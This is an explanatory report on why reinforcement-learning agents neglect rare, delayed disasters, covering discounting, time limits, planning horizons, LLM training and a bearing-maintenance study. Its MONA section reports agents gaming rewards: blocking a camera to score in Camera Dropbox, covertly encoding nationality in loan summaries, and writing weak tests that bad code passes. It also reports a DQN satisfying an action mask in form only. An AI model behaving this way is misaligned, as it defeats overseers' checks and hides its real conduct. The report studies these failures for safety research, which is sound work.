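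If we can express costs and benefits in money, at the value each will have when it occurs, then giving present and future people's well-being equal weight requires discounting resources, because wealth can earn a return. In one example, two generations live 50 years apart and share 100 units of wealth, which earns 3 per cent a year. If each receives 50 units, the later generation's share grows to about 220 by the time that generation is born. Giving about 80 units to the earlier generation and 20 to the later one leaves the two about equally well off.

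The next premise is that resources left unspent today can earn a return. Suppose a project costs $1 million now and yields $100 million in benefits after 100 years. At 5 per cent interest, the $1 million would grow to about $130 million, so people in the future would prefer that we invest the money instead.

They also assume that the proceeds reach the people who would have benefited from the project. Samida and Weisbach argue that this requires no agreement with future generations, since every generation already leaves a large legacy to the next and can increase it. If all of this holds, rejecting projects that earn less than the market return can make at least one generation better off and none worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

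Derek Parfit and Tyler Cowen, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), object that a higher return elsewhere doesn't make up for a loss unless someone actually compensates the people who suffer it. In one of Parfit's cases, a pollutant will cause deformities in people who will never receive compensation. Samida and Weisbach reply that governments can compensate people for large projects, at least within a country, and that treatment may become cheaper. They accept that their argument is weakest where transfers are hard.

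Another objection is that, as Cowen points out, we can't invest well-being for a return as we can invest dollars. A reward function is supposed to express what the designers care about, so in most tasks it is closer to well-being than to money. Greaves adds in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard framework approximates the effect of small changes to an expected future, so it can't accurately compare two very different futures, such as one in which a process continues and one in which it ends.

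### Can anyone compensate for a fatal loss?

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a return of about 1 per cent per step. If someone skipped the precaution and invested the 5 saved at that rate, it would grow to 761 after 500 steps. A thousand independent systems that all did this would together have 761,000, and on average one of them would suffer a loss of 10,000. Their owner could repair the damage and come out far ahead, so in this setting the agent's choice at γ = 0.99 is reasonable.

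With a single system, the 761 covers less than a tenth of the loss if the disaster happens. If the disaster ends the process, it may also wipe out the savings and leave nobody to compensate. Owning a thousand systems doesn't help either if one disaster destroys them all.

Most agents fail an earlier condition, because they have nothing to invest. The 5 they save by skipping the precaution is added to their score and earns nothing further. Greaves distinguishes between whether a project is better than consuming the money now and whether it is better than another investment. A high rate of return elsewhere matters only to the second question. An agent that skips the precaution faces the first, because it consumes the 5 it saves.

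The rate is also far too high for most tasks. Samida and Weisbach argue that long-run discount rates shouldn't exceed the growth rate of the economy. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, γ = 0.99 would suit an agent that makes one decision every six months. For an agent that makes ten decisions per second, γ would have to be within one ten-billionth of 1.

Discounting at the growth rate also removes the cap on the value of survival. That cap, r/(1 − γ), exists because the agent discounts rewards that don't grow. Samida and Weisbach note that when the discount rate equals the growth rate, a cost of 1 per cent of the economy today is equivalent to 1 per cent of the economy at any later date. Losing the whole economy in some distant year therefore counts as much as losing it this year, and the total value of surviving over an endless future has no limit.

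The best reply to the objection about compensation is that saved resources could prevent other disasters. *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* shows that if we discount costs but not benefits such as saved lives, postponing a programme always seems to improve it. If money doubles in 14 years while the price of saving a life stays the same, waiting 14 years saves twice as many lives, and the same reasoning then applies again. In the running example, 5 invested for 100 steps at 1 per cent becomes 13.7, enough for two similar precautions against later dangers. Skipping the first precaution would then reduce the total chance of disaster, even if nobody could ever compensate for a disaster.

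However, the result about postponement holds only if the ability to produce the benefit doesn't decline too quickly. Once a disaster passes the point of no return, the ability to prevent it drops to zero. Waiting can then be worthwhile only if the savings grow, the system survives long enough to use them, and there are other dangers they could prevent. For irreversible losses, Samida and Weisbach make the related suggestion of keeping discounting but using real option theory, which puts a value on keeping choices open. The Bellman equation already includes the value of the choices that a fatal disaster removes, but with γ = 0.99 it includes at most 100 steps' worth.

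Designers can account for other uses of a resource without relying on γ. They can include the agent's savings in the state, let those savings grow at the real rate, and add later precautions to its actions. An agent with γ close to 1 would then skip a precaution now if what it saved would buy more safety later, and take the precaution otherwise.

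## Finite horizons and disasters after the episode ends

Geometric discounting never reduces the weight of a distant loss to zero. An agent with a hard horizon adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores everything later, so it gives full weight to a loss on the last step it counts and none to a loss one step later. Hard horizons are common because most training takes place in episodes with a maximum length. Designers who use them often set γ to 1.

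Suppose the agent in the running example doesn't discount. With a horizon of 600 steps, it takes the precaution, because the expected loss of 10 exceeds the 5 units of reward it gives up. If the horizon is shortened to 400 steps, it skips the precaution, because the loss would come after the horizon. Under geometric discounting, a large enough penalty would still lead the agent to take the precaution, but a penalty beyond a hard horizon doesn't affect its choice, however large it is. Designers have to lengthen the horizon or attach the penalty to something that happens before it, such as a warning sign.

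### Taking more risks near the end

A hard horizon also makes survival worth less as the end approaches. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step without discounting, and a risky action adds a bonus of 0.1 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the run. If k steps remain, ending the run loses about k in reward, so the expected loss is 0.001k. The bonus is worth the risk once k falls below 100. (The exact threshold is about 95, because the agent will also collect bonuses in the remaining steps, which makes them slightly more valuable.)

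With a constant hazard and geometric discounting, the agent treated the risk the same way at every step. Here it avoids the risk for about the first 900 steps of a 1,000-step episode and takes it at every step after that, which gives a total chance of disaster of about 9 per cent. On the last step it has no future reward to lose, so any bonus is enough to make it take the risk. This is neglect if the designers need the same machine the next day. A penalty slightly above 100 for ending the run would prevent it, provided the damage shows before the episode ends.

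Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple example called the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap where it loses 1 at every later step. With a time limit, the best policy is to stay until the final step and then jump. If the episode never ended and γ were 0.99, jumping would have a value of −98, and the agent would never do it.

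The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward. When the agent could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, a move that Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

In another of their tasks, a driver behind a slow queue can wait, with a 50 per cent chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of moving up and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. With plenty of time, waiting gets the driver there safely. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking has the higher expected reward.

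Hiding the remaining time from the agent prevents the jump in the Last Moment problem, since an agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by always staying. But it also makes learning less reliable, because situations that look identical can have different returns depending on how much time is left. In the experiments with γ = 1, agents that couldn't observe the time often performed far worse.

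### Time limits that exist only in training

Often the real task has no time limit, and designers cut episodes short only so that the agent starts from many different situations. What the agent learns about the future then depends on how the algorithm treats these timeouts.

Many algorithms update a state's value after every step by moving the old estimate towards a target. The target is the reward r plus γV(s′), the discounted estimate of the next state's value. Using an estimate in place of rewards the agent hasn't yet received is called bootstrapping. When a run truly ends, no rewards follow, so the target is r alone. Pardo and colleagues describe a common mistake, which is to also use r alone when a time limit cuts a run short. This teaches the agent that nothing good or bad happens after the limit.

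Their correction is to keep bootstrapping at timeouts. If the time limit is T, the value of a state at time t is then

V(s) = E[rewards up to T, discounted + γᵀ⁻ᵗ V(s_T)]

The last term stands for everything after the cut-off. With this change, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep the one-legged robot hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

In the running example, treating a 400-step time limit as a true ending makes skipping the precaution appear harmless. Bootstrapping can account for the loss at step 500, but only if the agent has learned about it some other way. If every training episode starts at step 0 and stops at step 400, no episode includes the loss, so the estimate at step 400 can't reflect it. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely, which here means starting some episodes late enough to reach step 500. An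 endless task also requires γ below 1, and they used 0.99. The correction therefore replaces the hard cut-off with geometric decay, and at that γ the agent still skips the precaution.

Developers of coding agents now use a similar shortcut. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) stops runs early and trains on a prediction of the final reward. The resulting agent solved 57.8 per cent of validation tasks, 3.5 percentage points more than one trained on complete runs, while using about half as many tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes). The paper treats outcomes that can't be predicted from the early part of a run as noise that hampers learning. This seems reasonable for ordinary coding tasks, but a rare late disaster is also hard to predict early, so the method could filter it out along with the noise.

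### Planning with a short lookahead

A planner uses a model of the environment to simulate several courses of action, then carries out the best one or its first few steps. Simulation takes time and its errors build up, so planners usually look only a short way ahead. Suppose the car that needs 30 steps to stop has a planner that looks 10 steps ahead. Every plan seems harmless until the car is within 10 steps of hitting a pedestrian, and by then no plan can avoid the collision.

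A terminal condition corrects this by evaluating the state in which a plan ends. It can be a value added to the plan's reward, like the last term in the equation above, or a requirement, such as that the car can still stop in time when the plan ends. With a correct terminal value, even a one-step lookahead is enough, as in the Bellman equation.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested whether a planner would rank an expert's actions above 100 random sequences when the goal was 20 steps away. With a lookahead of 5 steps, the expert's actions ranked at the 33rd or 37th percentile on average, depending on the model, where 0 is best and 50 is chance. With 10 steps they ranked at about the 16th, and with 20 steps they always ranked first. In one task, closing a drawer, the 5-step planner ranked the expert's actions below most of the random sequences. These tasks contained no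 disasters, but most precautions are like the expert's actions in that their benefit appears only after the lookahead ends.

Looking further ahead can make an agent do worse if its horizon still ends before the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent chooses a path that looks better over two steps but is much worse over all three.

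### When the only reward comes at the end

In many tasks the agent receives a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that if every episode of such a task lasts exactly H steps, the expected return is γᴴ times the probability of success. This factor is the same for every policy, so the best policy remains the best for any γ above 0.

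The running example doesn't fit this theorem because the penalty for taking the precaution comes at the start. If it came at step 500 instead, the agent would compare 5γ⁵⁰⁰ with 10γ⁵⁰⁰ and take the precaution whatever γ was. The neglect therefore comes from the delay between the penalty and the loss.

The result changes if success or failure can end the episode early. A success at step T then counts for γᵀ, so earlier successes count for more. Suppose a hasty policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time, after 100 steps, and a careful policy succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, after 300 steps. At γ = 0.99, the hasty policy scores 0.33 and the careful one 0.05. The agent therefore chooses the hasty policy, even though it fails 100 times as often.

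Adalat and colleagues also give a bound on this distortion. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, the discounted score falls short of the true success probability by at most ξ whenever

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

For H = 1,000 and ξ = 0.05, γ must be at least about 0.99995. This gives an effective horizon of roughly 20,000 steps, or 20 times the longest episode. With this γ, the careful policy scores 0.98 and the hasty one 0.90.

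The bound guarantees a correct ranking only for policies whose success probabilities differ by more than ξ. A tolerance of 5 per cent is far too coarse for a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Lowering ξ to 0.001 requires γ of about 0.999999. Since the episodes have a maximum length, setting γ to 1 is simpler and removes the distortion.

### Discounting in language-model training

Most reinforcement learning of language models follows this pattern. Each token the model writes is a step, a complete response is an episode, and the reward usually comes once, when a program or another model grades the response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. *VAPO* (2025) reports this setting for a ByteDance training method, and *Reinforced MLLM* (2025)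 reports it for the Open-Reasoner-Zero system.

One reason is that a lower γ would penalise long answers relative to short ones, as *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that discounting would suppress the reward for a correct final answer, which is the goal of the training. Long responses make this a serious problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses context limits of 64,000 tokens for reasoning and 128,000 for tool use. Even with γ = 0.9999 per token, a reward after 64,000 tokens would keep less than 0.2 per cent of its weight.

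Agents that take many turns, for example to run a series of searches or commands, are a partial exception. *T²PO* (2026) calls per-turn discounting a standard approach for them. *ProCredit* (2026) compared a discount factor of 0.95 per turn with no discounting. Removing the discount raised task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to a "length tax" in discounting. The shortest of several successful runs of the same task nearly always earns the most credit, so the model learns to take fewer turns.

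Discounting also penalises precautions that take time. If an agent spends one extra turn checking its work, γ = 0.95 reduces the value of success by 5 per cent. The check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by a relative 5.3 per cent or so, for example from 90 to almost 95 per cent. The agent would therefore skip a check that prevents a 1 in 1,000 failure.

Experiments confirm that discounting makes models stop sooner. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), agents took more steps to gather information as γ rose from 0.5 to 1, and they explored too much when γ was near 1. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that a lower γ on the reward for correct answers made a model quickly abandon approaches that didn't seem to be working.

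However, shorter answers need not be worse. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtained shorter answers with the same average accuracy, but it reported only the discounted settings that had matched the undiscounted setting's accuracy during training. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would also barely change average accuracy.

*GEM* (2025) notes that discounting's incentive for efficiency doesn't work with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Developers who use GRPO have instead tuned the maximum number of turns, replacing geometric decay with a hard horizon. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for instance, allows up to 60 tool calls and 30,000 tokens.

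When γ is 1, an early mistake counts in full if it affects the final grade. The reward omits harm that occurs after the episode ends or that the grader doesn't see. Suppose a coding agent leaves out a safeguard to save effort, and the program passes every test but destroys a customer's data a year later. The agent still receives the full reward, and changing γ or the penalty for lost data would make no difference.

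Developers are trying to train on longer tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a move towards learning continuously from long interactions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists better use of longer-term training signals as an aim for future versions. Longer episodes delay the cut-off but don't remove it, since a program may run for years after the last test. A grader can partly compensate by judging the dangers that the finished work leaves behind, which is again a terminal condition.

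### Short horizons as a safety feature

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a short horizon, despite its drawbacks, can protect against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. They are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence. An agent that optimises only its next reward gains nothing from the first step of such a plan.

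Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), has the agent maximise the sum of the immediate reward and an approval score at each step. An overseer sets the approval score by judging how useful the action will be later, without observing what it leads to. Training ignores all rewards from later steps, as if γ were 0. Farquhar and colleagues also consider a horizon of several steps, and point out that a hard cut-off guarantees that rewards beyond it have no influence, whereas discounting only makes their influence fade.

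MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. Unlike the MONA model, the ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for one nationality than for another.

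The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

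Whether a longer horizon makes an agent safer depends on whether the reward function values distant outcomes correctly. In the running example, the disaster appears as a loss of 10,000, so an agent with a longer horizon acts to prevent it. The reward function in Camera Dropbox wrongly favors blocking the camera, and a longer horizon leads the agent to block it.

A short horizon without approval would not solve the running example. With MONA, an overseer who knows about the danger can add 10 to the reward for taking the precaution, which immediately outweighs its cost of 5. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true value of what follows, optimising one step at a time gives the best long-term policy. The method therefore relies on the overseer rather than the agent for foresight.

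An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise, and it can still cheat within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

Good approval may also be hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs. Short training may explain much of this shortfall, since the run had 1,536 steps and the original experiment had about a million.

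For rare disasters, the harder problem is how the overseer learns of the danger. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the simulated outcomes of each summary, the model again learned to covertly include nationality. Approval therefore has to be based on the overseer's predictions, and an overseer who has never heard of a danger will approve of skipping the precaution against it.

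## Rare disasters the agent fails to learn about

An agent, like an overseer, can be unaware of a danger. With γ at 0.9999, the precaution scores better under the objective in the running example, but the agent still has to learn that skipping it can lead to a loss. The only evidence is the loss itself, which occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs without the precaution.

### How much experience a rare loss takes

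If each run without the precaution has a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance that n such runs contain no disaster is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 runs this is 37 per cent, and the agent needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Runs in which the agent takes the precaution don't count towards the 3,000, so an agent that takes it half the time needs about 6,000 runs in total.

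After one disaster, the agent has evidence that the danger exists but too little data to estimate how likely it is. If the agent skips the precaution in 1,000 runs, its average loss is 0 with no disasters, 10 with one and 20 with two. To choose well, it has to distinguish an average loss of 10 from the loss of 5 it takes by using the precaution. The loss in a single run without the precaution has a standard deviation of about 316, so the agent needs roughly 16,000 such runs to bring the standard error down to 2.5, half the difference between 10 and 5.

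Few agents would collect that much data about a bad action. Suppose an agent keeps a running average of its losses from each action and always chooses the action with the better average so far. It skips the precaution until the first disaster, when its average loss from skipping becomes 10,000 divided by the number of skips. If that disaster comes after more than 2,000 skips, which happens 14 per cent of the time, the average is below 5 and the agent keeps skipping. If it comes on the 100th skip, the average is 100, and the agent would from then on take the precaution even if doing so lost 50 each time to prevent an average loss of 10.

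Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same problem for neural networks that learn to drive. Training averages over samples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network. Only a fraction ρ of the samples are safety-critical, and the rest add noise to the estimate but contribute nothing to it on average. Under a simplifying assumption, including them multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least 1/ρ, and ρ may be as small as one in a million. Liu and Feng add that the network needs both crashes and near misses, in which the car avoided the crash, to learn which actions help.

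With a simulator, designers can make the disaster more frequent and reduce its weight to compensate, a technique called importance sampling. If the disaster occurs in half of the simulated skips and each loss counts for 1/500 of its size, the average is still 10, but 16 runs give the accuracy that previously took 16,000. The designers must already know about the danger and have a good estimate of its probability.

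An agent whose objective focuses on the worst runs has even less data to learn from, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) note in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. *Safe Start* (2026) describes optimising decisions to prevent catastrophes as a largely open problem.

### Forgetting a disaster after learning to avoid it

An agent can forget what it learned about a disaster, even after encountering it many times. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method at the time. A DQN trains a neural network to estimate the return that follows each action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. It learns from a replay buffer, which usually stores only the agent's most recent experience.

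At first the agent runs into disasters often, and its replay buffer fills with them. The network learns to give low values to the actions that lead to them, so the agent stops taking those actions. Safe experience then replaces the disasters in the buffer. As the network trains on what remains, its estimates for the dangerous states drift too, because all its estimates share the same parameters. Sooner or later the agent returns to those states and the disaster happens again. A larger penalty doesn't break this cycle, because the record of the penalty is removed from the buffer along with the disaster. Keeping all past experience only slows the cycle, since disasters make up an ever smaller share of the buffer.

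The demonstration used a simple task called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and at each step moves 0.01 up or down, with random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is highest just before the upper edge, where the player falls off and the run ends. The best policy is to move up when below some threshold and down when above it.

The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but with further training it began to alternate between that policy and one that always climbs. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the rate of falls settled at a constant level instead of declining. A variant that learns about the policy it is actually following had the same problem.

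The remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a disaster within the next few steps, a window called the fear radius. After each disaster, the algorithm stores the states that came just before it in a danger buffer that it never empties. The fear network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. The agent receives a penalty proportional to this network's estimate for each state it enters.

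With intrinsic fear, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while the more successful agents with intrinsic fear failed a few hundred times. A fear radius of 20 steps worked better in Cart-Pole than one of 5, because five steps before a failure the pole was often already past saving. In the video game Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest only the score improved. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying disasters more often without a fear network, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

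Besides helping the agent remember disasters, intrinsic fear penalises it for entering a dangerous state, well before the disaster, so discounting shrinks the penalty less. Training the fear network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also makes it exaggerate rare dangers. In the running example, with a fear radius of 500, the states after the agent skips the precaution look the same whether or not a disaster follows. The fear network would therefore estimate the danger at 50 per cent or more, when it is really 0.1 per cent. With a large enough penalty, the agent would take the precaution, but it would also take one that reduced its reward by 15 and was not worth taking.

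The method also needs a reliable signal that a disaster has occurred, and at least one disaster to learn from. Lipton and colleagues warn that it may fail when a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because then no region is safer than another.

Later work has found forgetting well beyond DQNs. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured it in classification, regression, generative models and reinforcement learning, and found it in every deep learning setting they tried. They define forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions rather than a drop in its score, because a learner can lose knowledge without an immediate change in performance. This applies to an agent that forgets a disaster, since its score stays the same until it next meets the danger.

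Forgetting also affects agents that start from a trained model. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes a "state coverage gap", in which further training concentrates on the states an agent reaches early and erases good behaviour in states it would reach later. Such training could also erase a precaution that matters only late in a task.

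### Dangers missing from the designers' picture

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) considers rare disasters that people wrongly believe to be impossible, whereas the disasters discussed so far were at least possible in training. It argues that these "black swans", usually explained by a change in the world, can also occur in an unchanging world if people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

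Their model has three decision processes: the real one, the one people perceive, and the one an agent estimates from perceived data. They prove that with enough data the estimate approaches the perceived process. But the gap between the perceived and real processes has a lower bound that more data can't remove. This bound grows with the error in the perceived loss and with the probability of the overlooked events.

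A simulator that leaves out the disaster has the same effect in the running example. The agent's estimate of the average loss from skipping will settle at 0, when the real value is 10. A million more runs will only make the agent more certain of the wrong number, so the remedy is to change the simulator.

The theorem on how often people should expect a black swan to correct their beliefs is a less useful guide than the calculation with 0.999ⁿ above. As printed, its formula gives fewer steps for a 95 per cent chance of meeting a black swan than for a 50 per cent chance, and for small probabilities both numbers are negative.

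### Forecasting failures that testing misses

Testing has the same sampling problem as training. If one input in a hundred million causes a failure, a million tests will probably miss it, while ten billion uses will produce about a hundred failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) builds on a forecasting method by Jones and colleagues that needs no actual failures. The method scores each test by how close the system came to failing, fits a straight line to the highest scores on a suitable scale, and extends the line to the number of uses expected after release.

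The forecast goes wrong when the tests don't include the kind of case that turns out worst. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts labeled toxic in the dataset, using a score based on the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tried.

They also built a grid world in which about 0.15 per cent of layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87 per cent chance of including no such layout, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts includes about three on average. The agent can see the traps, but its scores on ordinary layouts are poor evidence of how it handles them.

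To remedy this, they train the agent so that its worst results are closer to the forecast. During training they repeatedly split a large set of layouts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and use the forecast error as a training signal. An agent could also reduce this error by doing worse on the tests, so the method blocks any part of the signal that would increase a risk score.

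In the grid world, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher return. When Schwarzer and Niekum also applied a fixed correction to the forecasts, the method did better than ordinary training, reducing the error by a factor of 52 compared with 26. The agent's largest shortfall from the best possible return fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 under ordinary training.

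This training needs many examples of the rare layouts, so it helps with dangers that are rare in testing but already known to the designers. The forecast also needs scores that vary before anything fails. In the running example, 999 out of 1,000 skips are identical and harmless, so the forecast has no trend to extend unless some warning sign distinguishes the riskier skips.

### A case study: maintaining bearings

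With real maintenance data, researchers can check which kind of neglect an agent shows. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026), from Hitachi America's Industrial AI Lab, compares planning with reinforcement learning on six simulated machine bearings. The simulation used records of real bearings that ran until they failed, after between 515 and 2,803 steps of 10 seconds. Each episode lasted 8,000 steps. A single crew could service one bearing per step, which made it as good as new.

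The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step a bearing runs and 25 for each service. Each failure adds another penalty, which the team set at five levels from 100 to 10,000. A failed bearing incurs no further penalties.

The planner looked 20 steps ahead and rejected every plan that contained a failure. The team compared it with a DQN and with PPO, a method that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. Both used γ = 0.99. The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

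| Failure penalty | Planner: cost | DQN: cost | DQN: failures | PPO: cost | PPO: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49,176 | 8,134 | 6.0 | 15,918 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 49,176 | 10,534 | 6.0 | 32,973 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 49,176 | 13,534 | 6.0 | 25,330 | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 49,176 | 37,534 | 6.0 | 47,427 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 49,176 | 66,856 | 5.7 | 54,780 | 1.2 |

The planner had no failures. The DQN let all six bearings fail at every penalty up to 5,000, and nearly all of them at 10,000. Raising γ to 0.999 changed nothing at penalties up to 5,000 and reduced failures only to 5.3 at a penalty of 10,000. Drawing each serviced bearing's new lifetime at random, instead of repeating its recorded one, gave similar results.

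Multiplying the penalty by ten during training also left the DQN's results unchanged for penalties up to 5,000. Another experiment used an action mask to forbid waiting whenever a working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left. The mask reduced the DQN's failures only to between 4.3 and 5, and PPO's to between 0 and 2.3, usually at a much higher cost.

The team suggests that discounting explains why the DQN never services anything. Failures occur hundreds of steps later, far beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps, so preventing them would seem to be worth less than the immediate cost of a service. The team calls this a plausible heuristic rather than a proof, and lists the exploration schedule, the replay buffer and errors in the network among the other possible causes.

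### Does discounting explain the result?

The following check is not in their paper. The arithmetic is this report's own and uses only the published costs and results.

The six lifetimes add up to 7,534 steps, so never servicing costs 7,534 plus six penalties. This matches the DQN's reported cost exactly at the four lower penalties, which confirms that it never serviced a bearing there. The planner's cost of 49,176 consists of 1,225 for 49 services and 47,951 for keeping the bearings running. Never servicing is therefore cheaper when the penalty is below about 6,940, as it is in four of the five settings.

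This happens because the cost model includes the cost of running a bearing but not the value of the work it does. A failure therefore saves money, just as negative rewards made ending a run attractive. If each running bearing also earned 2 per step, servicing would be cheaper overall at every penalty.

The DQN trained on discounted costs, not on this total, so the relevant moment is the last step before a failure, when a service can still prevent it. A service then costs 25, and the bearing's running cost of 1 per step adds about 99 at γ = 0.99. Later services bring the total to about 125. Letting the bearing fail costs the penalty, almost undiscounted because the failure is only a step away. The table gives the same comparison for other ways of weighing time.

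| Weighing of time | Penalty above which servicing pays | Settings in which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | about 125 | 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 |
| γ = 0.999 | about 1,020 to 1,060, depending on the bearing | 5,000 and 10,000 |
| No discounting, 8,000 steps | about 5,200 to 7,800, depending on the bearing | 10,000 |

The optimal discounted policy at γ = 0.99 services bearings in four of the five settings. Discounting only postpones the service, as it did with the precaution that stayed available until one step before the loss. The agent doesn't need perfect timing either, because at a penalty of 500, servicing a bearing at any point in the last 280 steps of its life is better than never servicing it.

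Contrary to the heuristic, raising γ makes servicing less attractive here, because it adds more weight to the future running costs than to a penalty one step away. PPO's results are also evidence against the heuristic, since PPO used the same γ of 0.99 and learned to prevent most failures when the penalty was 10,000.

The DQN's behaviour therefore suggests that it failed to learn, but how the team chose the final model complicates the evidence. The team saved each agent every 200 episodes and kept the version with the lowest undiscounted cost. At penalties of 500, 1,000 and 5,000, this rule ranks an agent that never services above one that has learned its discounted objective perfectly.

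The experiment with larger penalties shows that the rule for choosing the final version mattered. When the team multiplied a penalty of 1,000 by ten, PPO trained with the same penalty and seeds as ordinary PPO at the highest setting, 10,000, but it averaged 3.9 failures instead of 1.2. The main remaining difference was the penalty used to choose the final version, so this experiment can't show that agents ignore larger penalties.

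The DQN's result at 10,000 is the clearest evidence, because the discounted objective, the undiscounted total and the selection rule all favour servicing there. The DQN still let nearly everything fail, and its cost was about 17,700 higher than the planner's.

Random exploration may have kept the agent from experiencing failures. To explore, the DQN sometimes chose at random among seven actions: waiting, or servicing one of the six bearings. At the start every action was random, so each bearing was serviced about every 7 steps and almost never failed. The share of random actions later fell to 5 per cent, but random actions still serviced each bearing every 140 steps on average.

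If the agent made only the random services, then at the 5 per cent level the shortest-lived bearing would fail in about three of every four training episodes. The next three would each fail in 7 to 16 per cent of episodes, and the two longest-lived would almost never fail. That makes about one failure per episode, compared with six in the final test, when the random services stop. Judging by the training settings, the DQN also replayed each experience only about four times on average.

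The published averages at a cost of 10,000 give this account some support. They fit two seeds that never serviced a bearing and one that kept a single bearing alive with 20 services. If that seed never serviced the other five bearings, the averages fit only if the one it kept alive was the shortest-lived, whose failures would have appeared most often in training. PPO had no fixed share of random actions, so failures could reappear in its data as its choices became less random. Other causes are still possible, such as the difficulty of fitting costs of 1 and 10,000 with the same network.

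The costs also show how the DQN got around the action mask, which required a service but didn't specify which bearing. At penalties of 100 and 500, the reported cost exactly matches that of a policy that services the longest-lived bearing every time the mask forbids waiting, 853 times in total, and lets the other five fail. A mask that required the crew to service the bearing in danger would have prevented this, and shields apply the same idea more generally.

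### Telling the cases apart

The two comparisons described earlier, one under the designers' own weighting and one under the training objective, separate a risk worth taking from a faulty objective and from faulty learning. The bearing study suggests how to apply them in practice:

1. Make both comparisons at the last moment when the precaution still works, because an agent that skips it earlier may only be postponing it.
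2. Check whether the costs leave something out, such as the value of a working bearing, and whether the rule for choosing the final model favours skipping.
3. If both comparisons favour the precaution, count the disasters in the training data, including any that random exploration prevented. Then retrain with the same objective, but start some runs shortly before the point of no return, and make the disaster more frequent with a correspondingly smaller weight. An agent that now takes the precaution previously lacked data.
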